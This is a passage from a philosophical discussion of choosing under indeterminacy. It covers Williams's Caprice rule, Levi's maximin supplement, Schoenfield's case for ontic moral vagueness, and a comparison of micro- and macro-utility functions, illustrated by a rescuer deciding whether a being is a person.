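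Williams examines how to act when the relevant facts are indeterminate, using the example of Alpha, who cares only about himself and is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. Someone called Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can make a small investment now that will make Omega rich, or spend the money on a party.

| | Omega is Alpha | Omega isn't Alpha |
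|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Don't invest | 10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha an ordinary 50% chance of survival, the expected value would be 0 for investing and −40 for not investing, so he should invest. For the indeterminate case, Williams explores a rule called Caprice, which permits any option that is best on at least one admissible way of making things precise. Alpha may therefore invest or not, and the rescuer may save the being or choose the alternative.

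Caprice can permit a series of choices that leaves the rescuer worse off. Suppose the rescuer has already secured the good worth 0.5. Caprice permits giving it up to save the being, because that is an improvement if the threshold is 40. It then permits abandoning the being for a good worth 0.4, because that is an improvement if the threshold is 50. The rescuer ends up with 0.4 instead of 0.5, which is worse on every threshold. Williams answers that an arbitrary choice constrains later ones, so a rescuer who has treated the being as a person must go on doing so. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to his theory and proposes alternatives. It defends the view that rationality never essentially concerns how a person's attitudes fit together over time.

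The philosopher Isaac Levi preferred to add a second rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst case among those that Caprice permits. At worst, saving the being is worth 0, so the rescuer should take the alternative, which is worth 0.5. However, this verdict depends on how one measures the stakes. If outcomes are measured as losses relative to having both goods, saving the being means losing 0.5, while the alternative means losing a whole life if the being is a person. Levi's rule then favours saving the being. Expected value gives the same answer either way, because it depends only on the differences between options.

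### Indeterminacy in value itself

Supervaluation often goes with the idea that vagueness is a matter of language, so that the world itself is precise and people just haven't decided exactly what "person" means. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that language can't account for all vagueness if robust moral realism is true, meaning that moral properties are part of the fundamental structure of the world regardless of what anyone thinks about them.

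Schoenfield's argument is mostly about what is permissible. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and there seems to be no exact second at which looking away becomes wrong. If the vagueness lay only in the word "permissible", the word's meaning would presumably change slightly if people used it slightly differently. A parent in Darryl's position could then settle how long to look away by studying how people talk, which seems absurd. Some theories of meaning keep the reference of moral words fixed when usage changes, but Schoenfield argues that they either fail to account for the vagueness or place it in the world. Epistemicism faces the same problem, because Williamson explains our ignorance of the boundaries by saying that they shift with small changes in usage.

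Schoenfield argues by elimination and offers no independent defence of vagueness in the world. She accepts that someone who finds the idea incoherent could reject robust realism or deny that morality is vague. Wen has since proposed a theory on which the reference of moral words does shift. It is meant to suit a minimal form of moral realism. Dougherty leaves worldly vagueness aside because he found no interesting consequences of it for metaethics, not because he thinks it unpromising.

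If value is indeterminate in this way, even someone who knew everything couldn't say whether saving the being is worth 1 or 0. One could still represent the situation with three macro-utilities, one for each threshold, as supervaluation does. But suppose a community adopted 50 as the threshold for "person", making it true that the being isn't a person. This would resolve the vagueness if it were only in the word. If the value itself is vague, the decision would change what the word means, but the being's value would still be indeterminate.

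Indeterminate value doesn't by itself determine what the rescuer should do. The rescuer could choose by caprice or by expected value. Williams notes that on one theory of worldly indeterminacy, which he developed with Elizabeth Barnes, people can be uncertain about an unsettled matter just as they can be uncertain about whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains. A rescuer could then assign a probability of 1/3 to the being's having the value of a person and choose the alternative after all.

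### Whether micro-utilities avoid the problem

A micro-utility is precise because it gives every microstate a number, but that alone doesn't make it better than a macro-utility built on a vague word. Suppose both are 1 when the being is a person and 0 when it isn't. Both then have to jump between the same two neighbouring microstates, because they give every microstate the same value.

Alpha's case shows that more physical detail doesn't help either. Williams assumes that Alpha knows exactly which configurations of particles will result from each of his choices, but whether those configurations include Alpha remains unsettled. The vagueness arises in translating from particles to persons, a step that both kinds of utility function require.

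A micro-utility can avoid large jumps by rising gradually with the number of features, but so can a macro-utility with 101 cells, one for each number from 0 to 100. If each feature adds 0.01, the being is worth 0.45 and the alternative is still better. Neither function would track whether something is a person. Schoenfield mentions that a moral theory that uses only such scales, with no on/off terms, might contain no vagueness about what is permissible. Someone who values persons as such can't use this solution at either level.

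Thoma (2026) warns that a precise model of how people choose may attribute a definite attitude to somebody who doesn't have one. For example, setting the threshold at 50 would attribute a view about where persons begin to a rescuer who has none, whether the threshold appears in π or is implicit in the values of U.

One modest advantage of macro-utilities is that they show where the vagueness is. Kosoy accepts that the model of a person in a macroscopic utility function may have a fuzzy boundary. In the example, the rescuer can keep a single V, on which saving a person is worth 1, and combine it with three different maps from microstates to macrostates. Someone who starts from microstates has three different utility functions and needs the concept of a person to explain what they have in common.
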